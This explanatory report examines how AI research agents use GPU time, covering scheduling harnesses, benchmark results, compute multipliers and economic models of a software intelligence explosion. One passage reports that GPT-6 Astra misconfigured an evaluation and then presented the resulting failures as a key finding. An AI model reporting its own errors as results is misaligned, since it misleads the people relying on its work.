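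In one task, the agent had to find which ways of shrinking the key-value cache keep a model within two points of its original score on every test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose two short tests as early checks for each method. After half an hour, one method had scored 59.96, compared with 62.42 for the original model. The agent rejected it seven seconds later, and the program cancelled three of the method's tests, including an 8.1-hour one. The run took 4.5 hours, while an unaided run with the same model took 9.7.

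Across 39 combinations of model and task, covering five models, the harness cut the average run from about 1.8 times the length of the careful schedule to 1.14 times, a little over a third less time. The time beyond the careful schedule fell by 82%, from an average of 0.8 times the schedule's length to 0.14 times.

The harness saved about 90% of the extra time for the three Claude models, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The team adjusted it on the same nine tasks, so it would probably help less on new ones. It also uses tokens, and a typical run cost less than $15 with the Claude models but up to $183 with Astra, which could cancel out the savings on a short task.

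In an earlier version, agents followed a written plan without the program. This version did as well as the harness on a task where the main saving came from rejecting one optimizer early. On a table of 40 tests, Haiku took 1.27 times as long as the best schedule when it had only the written plan, and 1.00 times as long when it had the harness. These results suggest that planning may be enough to avoid unneeded experiments, while the program helps to schedule many jobs. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which a program assigns free GPUs to waiting experiments and language models decide which experiments to run.

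The harness still depends on the agent to judge when the evidence is sufficient, which is part of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. In another task, the agent compares three optimizers using up to 49 training runs, and the careful schedule stops after 24 because the answer is already clear. The harness can stop early only if the agent's plan specifies when to check the results. Opus included such checks in 15 of 16 plans, but Haiku never did. Across the three Claude models, 17 of 48 plans completed all 49 runs and took about twice as long as necessary.

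Some evidence from experiments on real GPUs suggests that better planning helps. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight H200s for 12 hours to improve published scientific models, and identified underused resources as one of the agents' three recurring weaknesses. They then added written advice on finding ideas and managing experiments, with regular checklists. The average improvement over the published results rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. But they added all the advice together, so better ideas may explain more of the gain than better use of the GPUs.

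### At most 1.9 times the hardware, once

If a fraction u of an agent's GPU time is useful, removing all the waste multiplies the useful work by 1/u. With u at 0.52, the useful work could increase by a factor of at most 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Removing only the idle time would increase it by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35, and removing only the unneeded work by 1/0.78, or 1.28.

The ceiling varies a lot from task to task:

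| Task | Needed | Unneeded | Idle | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among nine optimizers | 22% | 69% | 9% | 4.5× |
| Find cache methods that keep the model's scores | 23% | 38% | 39% | 4.3× |
| Compare three optimizers | 42% | 40% | 17% | 2.4× |
| Results table on eight GPUs | 53% | 1% | 46% | 1.9× |
| Choose among five optimizer set-ups (A) | 66% | 20% | 15% | 1.5× |
| Choose among five optimizer set-ups (B) | 67% | 20% | 13% | 1.5× |
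| Choose among seven data filters | 70% | 0% | 30% | 1.4× |
| Results table, tests listed | 71% | 1% | 28% | 1.4× |
| Results table, tests not listed | 71% | 2% | 28% | 1.4× |
| All tasks | 52% | 22% | 26% | 1.9× |

Agents cannot achieve all of this gain. On the eight-GPU table, even the best schedule leaves GPUs idle while the longest test finishes, so the realistic ceiling there is about 1.6. But a better experiment can reduce the work needed. In the comparison of three optimizers, some agents with the harness chose a valid test that needed fewer training runs, and the fastest took 0.64 times as long as the careful schedule.

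Even the full 1.9 is a one-time gain from removing waste, whereas a laboratory can keep buying GPUs. The nine tasks were chosen for their waste, so the maximum gain for an ordinary workload is probably lower.

ComputeWise also measures speed, not originality. Its jobs and answers existed before the agent started, so no agent could ask a better question or discover something unexpected. Unneeded experiments are harder to identify in open-ended research, because a run that doesn't affect the current decision may lead to the next idea. Saving GPU time also does little to help an agent that designs experiments too small to support its claims, as Codex often did in the papers Zhang and colleagues inspected.

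### Idle hardware in real runs

Agents were already leaving spare GPUs unused in 2024. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 75 Kaggle competitions with different hardware. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The two-GPU figure has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The team read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. AIRA2, which gave every GPU its own worker, later did much better with four GPUs than with one.

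More recent agents still often fail to use a GPU at all. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), where agents predict measured scientific results, 98% of runs checked for a GPU but only 22% completed any work on one. The share that completed GPU work ranged from 7% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro to 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Among the runs that tried to use a GPU, 36% hit a GPU error, most often because a software library failed to load. Agents can also leave most of their GPU time unused. Huang and colleagues reported that one agent in RSI Arena stopped after using 19 of its 1,000 GPU-hours.

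Low GPU use isn't always a mistake. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) recorded one agent's GPU activity on six tasks. The agent kept four GPUs busy for most of a pre-training task, but barely used its single GPU when the task was to build the software around a model.

Agents waste some of their compute by repeating mistakes. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly fix the same bugs, then leave much of their budget unused instead of tuning their models. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, that study found that 46% of one agent's attempts hit a bug it had already seen in the same run.

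#### A tool for parallel jobs

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five recent conference papers, removed each paper's new method and asked agents to invent one that beat the older methods. A GPT-5 agent averaged 39% of the original papers' scores. With a tool for running several jobs in the background, its average fell to 13%, and the share of sub-tasks it completed fell from 26.5% to 11.2%.

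In one case, the agent started three training jobs, assumed they had failed because their logs were empty, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Claude Code made the opposite mistake in another test. Its training had crashed, but it checked the log at least six times over eight hours, noticed that the file had stopped changing, and decided that the output was probably delayed. Garikaparthi and colleagues point out that high GPU utilization doesn't rule out a complete failure, because a stuck job can show 100% use.

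The result is a reason for caution about that agent more than about parallel work. The agent seems to have had only one run per task with the tool, compared with three without it, and scores varied widely between runs. All the jobs also shared one GPU, which limited the benefit of running them together. Time wasn't the main problem, since the results did not improve when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 of model calls.

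#### Reminders that lowered scores

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested reminding an agent to use its resources more efficiently in 14 MLE-bench competitions. The agent received the reminder whenever its CPU or GPU use dropped below 50%. Its average place on the human leaderboards fell from the 59th percentile to the 51st, a drop of 7.8 points (95% interval 1.7 to 13.9).

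The agent may have responded by running less useful experiments, as in ComputeWise, but the interruptions alone could explain the drop. The messages could arrive every five minutes, or up to 144 times in a 12-hour run. Low CPU use was enough to trigger one, even when the GPU was fully busy. In a separate test, Brilliantov and colleagues found that just four messages about elapsed time lowered the average by 5.5 points. Removing the agent's tools for background jobs made no significant difference.

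### Athanor kept its GPUs busy

Athanor, the system in which four agents improved a small language model, shows that agents can use GPUs well when the software is good. Zhou and colleagues report that jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours. The GPUs were computing for about 75% of the time, and less than 1% was lost to GPUs waiting for their agents.

Two kinds of delay explain roughly two-fifths of the gap between 93% and 75%. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of answers and learns from their scores, so each step has to wait for the longest answer. This left GPUs almost idle for 155 GPU-hours. Starting jobs used about 90 more. An agent could not fix either delay just by submitting more jobs.

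Athanor's agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs and only 3.6% reasoning. Jobs run in the background, and the system sends the agent each result when it is ready, so an agent can run several experiments at once. Because experiments took up so much of the time, faster GPUs would probably have shortened the campaign considerably.

More GPUs might not have led to a much better model. The first $2,400 of spending raised the best score on the agents' own tests from 16 to about 60, at roughly $55 a point. The last six points cost about $8,000, or $1,300 a point. Later gains are usually harder, so the extra spending wasn't necessarily wasted. But Zhou and colleagues think the clearest limit was the number of different ideas the agents tried. All four agents ran the same model, and within an hour they had all built their training data around the same public dataset. They later tried alternatives,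 which scored lower, and soon dropped them.

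## Equal hardware, different researchers

Agents with identical GPUs can get very different results. In August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power, published a test of 18 language models on the same problem, each with the same eight GPUs. The best run with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, while the best run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Earlier results from AIRA2 also suggested that the choice of model matters, since switching to a newer model raised its score more than going from four GPUs to eight did.

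A better researcher can therefore substitute for extra hardware. But better researchers may also find more uses for hardware, so they won't necessarily need less of it.

### Eighteen models on the same machine

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs of the nanoGPT speedrun. The agent starts with a script that trains a 124-million-parameter language model and tries to reach a fixed prediction error in as few training steps as possible. The original script needs 3,290 steps, and the best human entry, which was still awaiting acceptance, needs 2,600. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access.

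To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times with random seeds it could not change. The average error had to fall below the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Gap closed after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed by best result | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
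| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (Kimi Code) | 3,135 | 22% | 2,974 | 46% | 5.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 25% | 3,105 | 27% | 2.0 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 7% | 3,232 | 8% | 3.7 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

The headline figures exaggerate the difference between the models, because Fable 5's best run lasted about eight times as long as GPT-5.5's. The two were 224 steps apart at 24 hours, compared with 508 at the end. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on every measure, including when Prime Intellect compared the models' best runs after equal numbers of experiments and output tokens.

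Small differences in the table mean little. Two runs of the same model with the same scaffold typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so Fable's 35-step lead over Opus at that point could easily be luck. Its larger lead over GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be luck.

The way runs were selected also distorts the comparison. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day, and continued only the most promising one. If results follow a bell curve, a typical difference of 54 steps between runs implies a standard deviation of about 48. The best of three runs would then be about 41 steps better than average, and the best of nine about 71. A model with nine runs would therefore look about 30 steps better than an equally good model with three. The test averaged between eight and nine runs per model, so some models had many more than three.

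Prime Intellect also made Prime Agent, one of the scaffolds in the test. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with it and 2,974 with Moonshot's own Kimi Code, a difference also within the noise.

### What the better agents did

Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed in how they tested those ideas.

The instructions gave the agents an estimate of how much results vary by chance, but the estimate was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent made its own measurement of this variation, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs, the agent also found that the result changes a little even when the same recipe runs twice with the same seed, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable.

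This discovery can save a lot of compute. Noise between reruns is much smaller than noise between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller improvements by testing two recipes on the same seed. Suppose rerun noise is a third of seed noise, and a lucky seed helps both recipes equally. One comparison on a shared seed is as precise as the average of nine comparisons on different seeds, because averaging nine results cuts the noise to a third.

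The stronger agents repeated borderline tests on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Weaker agents gave up on whole families of ideas after one seed, or took a crash as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

Stronger agents also retried ideas that had failed earlier. A change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another, and Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting after the rest of its recipe had changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but improved it together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

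Sometimes the best decision was not to use the GPUs. When an optimizer called SOAP performed terribly in training, Kimi K3 reproduced the problem in a tiny simulation, found the cause and fixed it. The repaired version was still worse than the existing optimizer, so the agent dropped it. In another run, however, Kimi K3 used a simulation to find nearly ideal settings for part of the optimizer, and they made the real training slightly worse.

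### Measuring taste in GPU-hours

A model could do badly in the speedrun because it has poor research taste or because it writes poor code. *TasteVal*, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026, separates the two. The model being tested describes experiments in words. A second agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. Each run has 40 hours of GPU time, counted only while the GPU is busy, so thinking uses none of it. The whole run must finish within 120 hours.

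The team keeps its eight tasks secret so that models cannot train on them. In a similar task that was not used, the agent has to pick 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts unseen text well.

The team recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts directed the same coding agent within the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

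#### How to calculate a compute multiplier

Two researchers rarely finish with the same score, so the benchmark compares them at the weaker one's final score. It counts the full 40 hours for the weaker researcher and only the hours needed to first reach that score for the stronger one. The compute multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's.

Suppose the expert finishes on 70 points and the model first reaches 70 after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2, and the model has saved 20 GPU-hours. If the model instead finishes on 60 points and the expert passed 60 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

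The team averages results across runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 2 and a 0.5 average to 1. For models far from the human level, it uses intermediate reference models, because a direct comparison cannot distinguish between very weak models.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to expert | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 | 24 |
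| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.89 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 means it typically needs about 17 GPU-hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The multiplier compares time on one GPU, so it doesn't mean that Opus with one GPU would match an expert with 2.3 GPUs.

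The intervals are wide because the multipliers vary greatly between tasks. Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the human baseline. But the baseline is demanding, since it uses the best human attempt on each task, while a model's figure is the average of its six runs.

The final scores are much closer together. They measure progress beyond a deliberately weak starting solution, with the expert's progress set at 1. Opus 5.5 matched the expert in less than half the time, with more than half of its GPU budget left, but finished only 14% ahead. The last 23 hours added fairly little, even for the best researcher in the test. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, while the final score has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

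The researchers' habits also differed. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results vary, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. This seems to have done little harm, probably because the tasks were designed to have precise scores. Experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable often put several training runs into one experiment, so the number of experiments proposed is a poor measure of how many models each researcher trained.

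Like Prime Intellect, the team looked for inventions and found none. It had a model classify 540 submissions, and all of them tuned, combined or modified published methods. The human experts' submissions did the same, so this test gives no reason to think people would have been more inventive with 40 GPU-hours.

The results depend on the models having a clear score to aim for. *TasteVal* hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the human experts never attempted the tasks with the scoring method hidden. Still, the drop suggests that a model loses part of its advantage when it has to work out for itself what counts as progress.

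### Buying thought instead of GPU time

Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with reasoning effort, from 0.58 at low to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. It was 2.11 in the set-up that kept the model thinking while experiments ran. In that set-up, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would cancel an experiment.

The last step is probably smaller than these figures suggest. On the six tasks the team used to compare the four settings, the extra thinking raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.38. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, or no improvement.

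If the true factor is 1.38, the model needs 29 GPU-hours for what used to take 40, or 28% less. But the extra thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53%. If costs build up evenly during a run, then with a single H100 at $2.50 an hour, the same result takes less time but costs 1.11 times as much (1.53/1.38).

If each experiment needed hundreds of GPUs, GPU rental would make up nearly all of the cost. A 28% saving would then easily pay for the extra tokens, provided that thinking helps as much with large experiments as with small ones.

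An agent can save GPU time by predicting results, because it can skip experiments whose outcomes it already knows. The team asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Using the run's last score as the prediction gave an error of 0.61 on the team's scale, and unavoidable noise set a floor of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between that baseline and the floor. They could skip some experiments, but they still had to run many others.

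### How much a dollar buys

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares agents and people by total spending. Its expenditure horizon, published in July 2026, is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human makes more on larger ones. RE-Bench, a comparison METR published in 2024, found the same pattern between agents and human experts.

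METR tested six models on a version of the speedrun that counts training time instead of steps. Each run was limited to five days and $10,000, including GPU costs, according to Prime Intellect. The agents started from a script that people, with some help from AI, had already improved 78 times. METR calculated from interviews and an AI judge's estimates that a person needs about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make training another 1% faster.

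Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 about $2,300. A person who gains 1% for every $2,500 spent would gain about 1.3% with $3,300, the same as Opus. With $10,000, the person would gain 4%, while Opus gained about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% gain cost a person $1,000, Opus's horizon would drop to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because their costs include GPU time and the human estimate doesn't. The agents had 32 H100s throughout, and experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would make the runs much cheaper without making the final scripts much faster.

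The two human contributors METR interviewed each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

On four of its tasks, *TasteVal* found no budget at which people were more cost-effective than Opus 5.5. A run with Opus cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in wages. This result likely differs from the speedrun's because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and because the tasks were new, so easy improvements were still available. The speedrun's contributors had already found most of the easy ones.

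### More GPUs need more than one idea

If ideas are the bottleneck, eight GPUs testing versions of one idea may achieve little more than one GPU would. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) tested this by making agents' ideas less varied. The agents ran DeepSeek R1 in one of two scaffolds and attempted 22 of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. The normal instructions encouraged each agent to make its first five ideas different, while the altered instructions asked for similar ones.

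When the agents were instructed to keep their ideas similar, the share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one scaffold and from 47.0% to 38.6% with the other. The instructions did change the ideas. The share of tasks in which the five ideas used no more than two types of model rose from 40% to 70%.

About half of the drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The less varied agents repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also had ideas that worked. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from having other ideas to try when the agent couldn't implement one. The effect may be smaller with newer models, because better programmers would have this problem less often.

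The experiment shows that less variety than usual hurts, but not that more would help. Audran-Reiss and colleagues also found that agents with more varied ideas won more medals across 11,000 runs, but the better models tended to have more varied ideas, so variety may not be the cause.

More ideas help an agent only if it can use them. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave agents additional ideas from people or another AI system, but this did not consistently improve the agents' results on machine-learning research problems.

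### Judgement without a score

In the speedrun and TasteVal, the agent gets feedback on how well it is doing. Most research provides no such feedback, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on that kind of work. Its staff grade the models' output by the standards they apply to human employees, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

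Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November 2026 none of six recent models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

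More compute wouldn't necessarily help, as a pilot experiment from the first version of the test, in October, shows. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. With ten times the compute, it could have run the same flawed experiment ten times as often and become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

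The test is only indirect evidence about research agents, because it didn't vary or equalise hardware and its tasks include work such as graphic design. The October version had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which is too few to show much about any one kind of work.

### Does better judgement replace GPUs?

For a fixed goal, it does, just as avoiding unneeded runs and idle GPUs does.

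But laboratories usually want the best result they can get, and in that case which researcher gains more from extra GPU time depends on how quickly the returns to compute shrink. Suppose every doubling of GPU time adds ten points to the score, and researcher B has twice the multiplier of researcher A. B will be ten points ahead with any amount of GPU time, and both will gain the same ten points from going from 40 GPU-hours to 80.

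The better researcher gains less from extra hours if returns shrink faster than this, for example because the score is close to its maximum, and more if they shrink more slowly.

The speedrun suggests that returns also diminish more slowly for better researchers. After its first 24 hours on eight GPUs, Fable 5 saved another 284 steps by day 8.7, which is about three more doublings of its running time at roughly 91 steps each. Opus 5 saved about 81 steps per doubling, Kimi K3 with Kimi Code 69, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45. Sonnet 5 saved 15 and Muse Spark 1.1 only 4. If the models differed only in their multipliers and every doubling of compute was worth the same, these numbers would be equal.

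The figures are rough because each comes from one run that Prime Intellect chose to continue, and luck can shift a result by 50 steps. But METR saw a similar pattern, in which GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made little or no real progress however much they spent, while newer models kept improving as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars. In *TasteVal*, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their test score after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

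All of this evidence comes from giving agents more time or money, not more GPUs at once. METR's engineers had the impression that agents became slightly more ambitious when given four eight-GPU machines instead of one, but the engineers did not test this formally. A direct test would run a strong agent and a weak one on the same task for the same number of hours, each with one GPU and with eight. If the strong agent gained more from the extra seven GPUs, better judgement in agents would be a reason to buy more hardware.

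## Economic models of compute and research labour

A company that automates its research could gain the equivalent of thousands of extra researchers much faster than it could build new data centres. How much this would speed up its research depends on how well the extra labour can replace GPUs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, but nobody has a reliable estimate of it for AI research. A study of four AI companies found that labour and compute replace each other easily under one set of assumptions and not at all under another.

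The answer matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which better software makes AI progress accelerate rapidly on a roughly fixed amount of hardware. If research needs ever more experiment compute, that acceleration would soon stop.

### What unlimited researchers could do with fixed compute

The usual starting point is the production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

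F = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is the pace of progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for fixed compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits the pace of progress however much labour is added. When σ is 1 (ρ = 0), the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^a × L^(1 − a). The pace then has no upper limit, but each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

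Suppose compute K and labour L both equal 1 today, so the rate of progress F is also 1, and the weight a is 0.5. If ρ is −0.4 and compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, so even an unlimited number of researchers would raise F to only 0.5^(−2.5) = 5.7. Eight times the compute with the same labour gives F = (0.5 × 8^(−0.4) + 0.5)^(−2.5) = 2.3.

| ρ | Elasticity | 8 times the compute | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
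|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.3× | 4.8× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.5× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 2.7× | 17× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.8× | 30× | No ceiling |

The ceilings are extremely sensitive to ρ, but the gain from a small increase in compute barely changes with it. With 10% more compute, progress would be 4.8% faster at ρ = −1 and 4.9% faster at ρ = 0. A company therefore can't work out its ceiling by buying a few more GPUs and measuring how much they help.

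The ceilings also depend on the weight a. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. If a is two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

### Opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and staff that will do the research it wants. This leads to an equation for experiment compute per employee, K/H, where w is the wage and r is the price of compute:

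ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Compute per employee would stay the same if σ were 0 and double if σ were 1. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies a sixfold increase and strong substitution between compute and labour. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

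In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which depends on experiment compute divided by the compute for training the company's main models. A company that increases both tenfold can't run any more of these experiments. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

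The two versions give different results because training runs grew so quickly. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Wages' share of spending still declined, which suggests that companies could not use more staff to avoid the increasingly expensive experiments.

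#### The missing data on experiments

Whitfill and Wu's weakest data are on experiment compute. Their only source was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so they effectively assume a constant number of near-frontier experiments. They warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

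The assumption also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the second equation. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices, after adjusting for training compute. The equation explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but much of that fit comes from having the same figures on both sides.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two figures may define experiments differently. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, σ would not be affected. But if the ratio changed over time, both of the original estimates could be wrong.

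The other data are patchy too. Staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The sample has 27 company-years, although the date ranges listed for the four companies add up to only 25.

| Data or method | σ for compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
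| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Standard errors are in brackets. The first column varies more than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe these results as qualitatively similar. σ falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which would make the inputs weak complements, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is compatible with either substitutes or complements. The second column is more consistent, but every figure in it relies on a ratio between experiment and training compute that nobody measured year by year.

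Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed a great deal. This is only weak evidence against the first version, because the figures for experiment compute are just the training figures divided by three. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

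### Epoch AI's case that compute will limit progress

Without good data from AI companies, people on both sides have argued from other industries and from the history of AI. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research needs both thought and experimental data, and that neither can fully replace the other. If so, a software intelligence explosion would last only until the AI researchers ran short of experiments and needed more GPUs, which depend on factories and supply chains outside the company.

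Of the software fields that Epoch AI compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress. Both have been growing by a factor of three to four a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but heavy investment could have raised both. Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison is also weak evidence on whether more thought could replace some of the experiments.

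Epoch AI also cites a study of US manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI estimates that this elasticity would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the CES function with equal weights, 0.7 corresponds to ρ = −0.43 and a ceiling of about five times the starting output. The third argument is that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating science.

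All of this evidence is indirect, and Epoch AI describes it as low in quality. Epoch AI concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely but possible.

### Forethought's reply

The research organisation Forethought answered this argument in detail in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It accepts that compute could become a limit but expects it to matter much later. Its best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the ceiling is at least 32 and has little effect until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

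One objection to applying evidence from manufacturing to AI research is that factory studies usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could change the ratio by a factor of thousands. Another is that these studies count additional workers of the same kind, while AI researchers may become smarter and faster. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every employee were as good as the best one, and the median guess was a factor of six.

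The elasticity may also rise over time. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has to use its existing machines at first, but it can later reorganise production around them. Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, and Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also concentrate on research that needs few GPUs, such as improving the scaffold around a model.

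Forethought also rejects values of ρ below about −0.3, because they would limit the speed-up from abundant AI labour to less than tenfold, which it considers implausible. This argument is less convincing because it depends on already having good grounds to expect a larger speed-up, which is close to the point in dispute. Forethought's grounds are mostly conversations with AI researchers and a list of things that abundant labour could improve.

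#### What has happened since AlexNet

The growth of compute since 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet helped start the deep-learning boom, is better evidence against strong complementarity. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over 13 years, that multiplies it by between 67 million and 1.2 billion.

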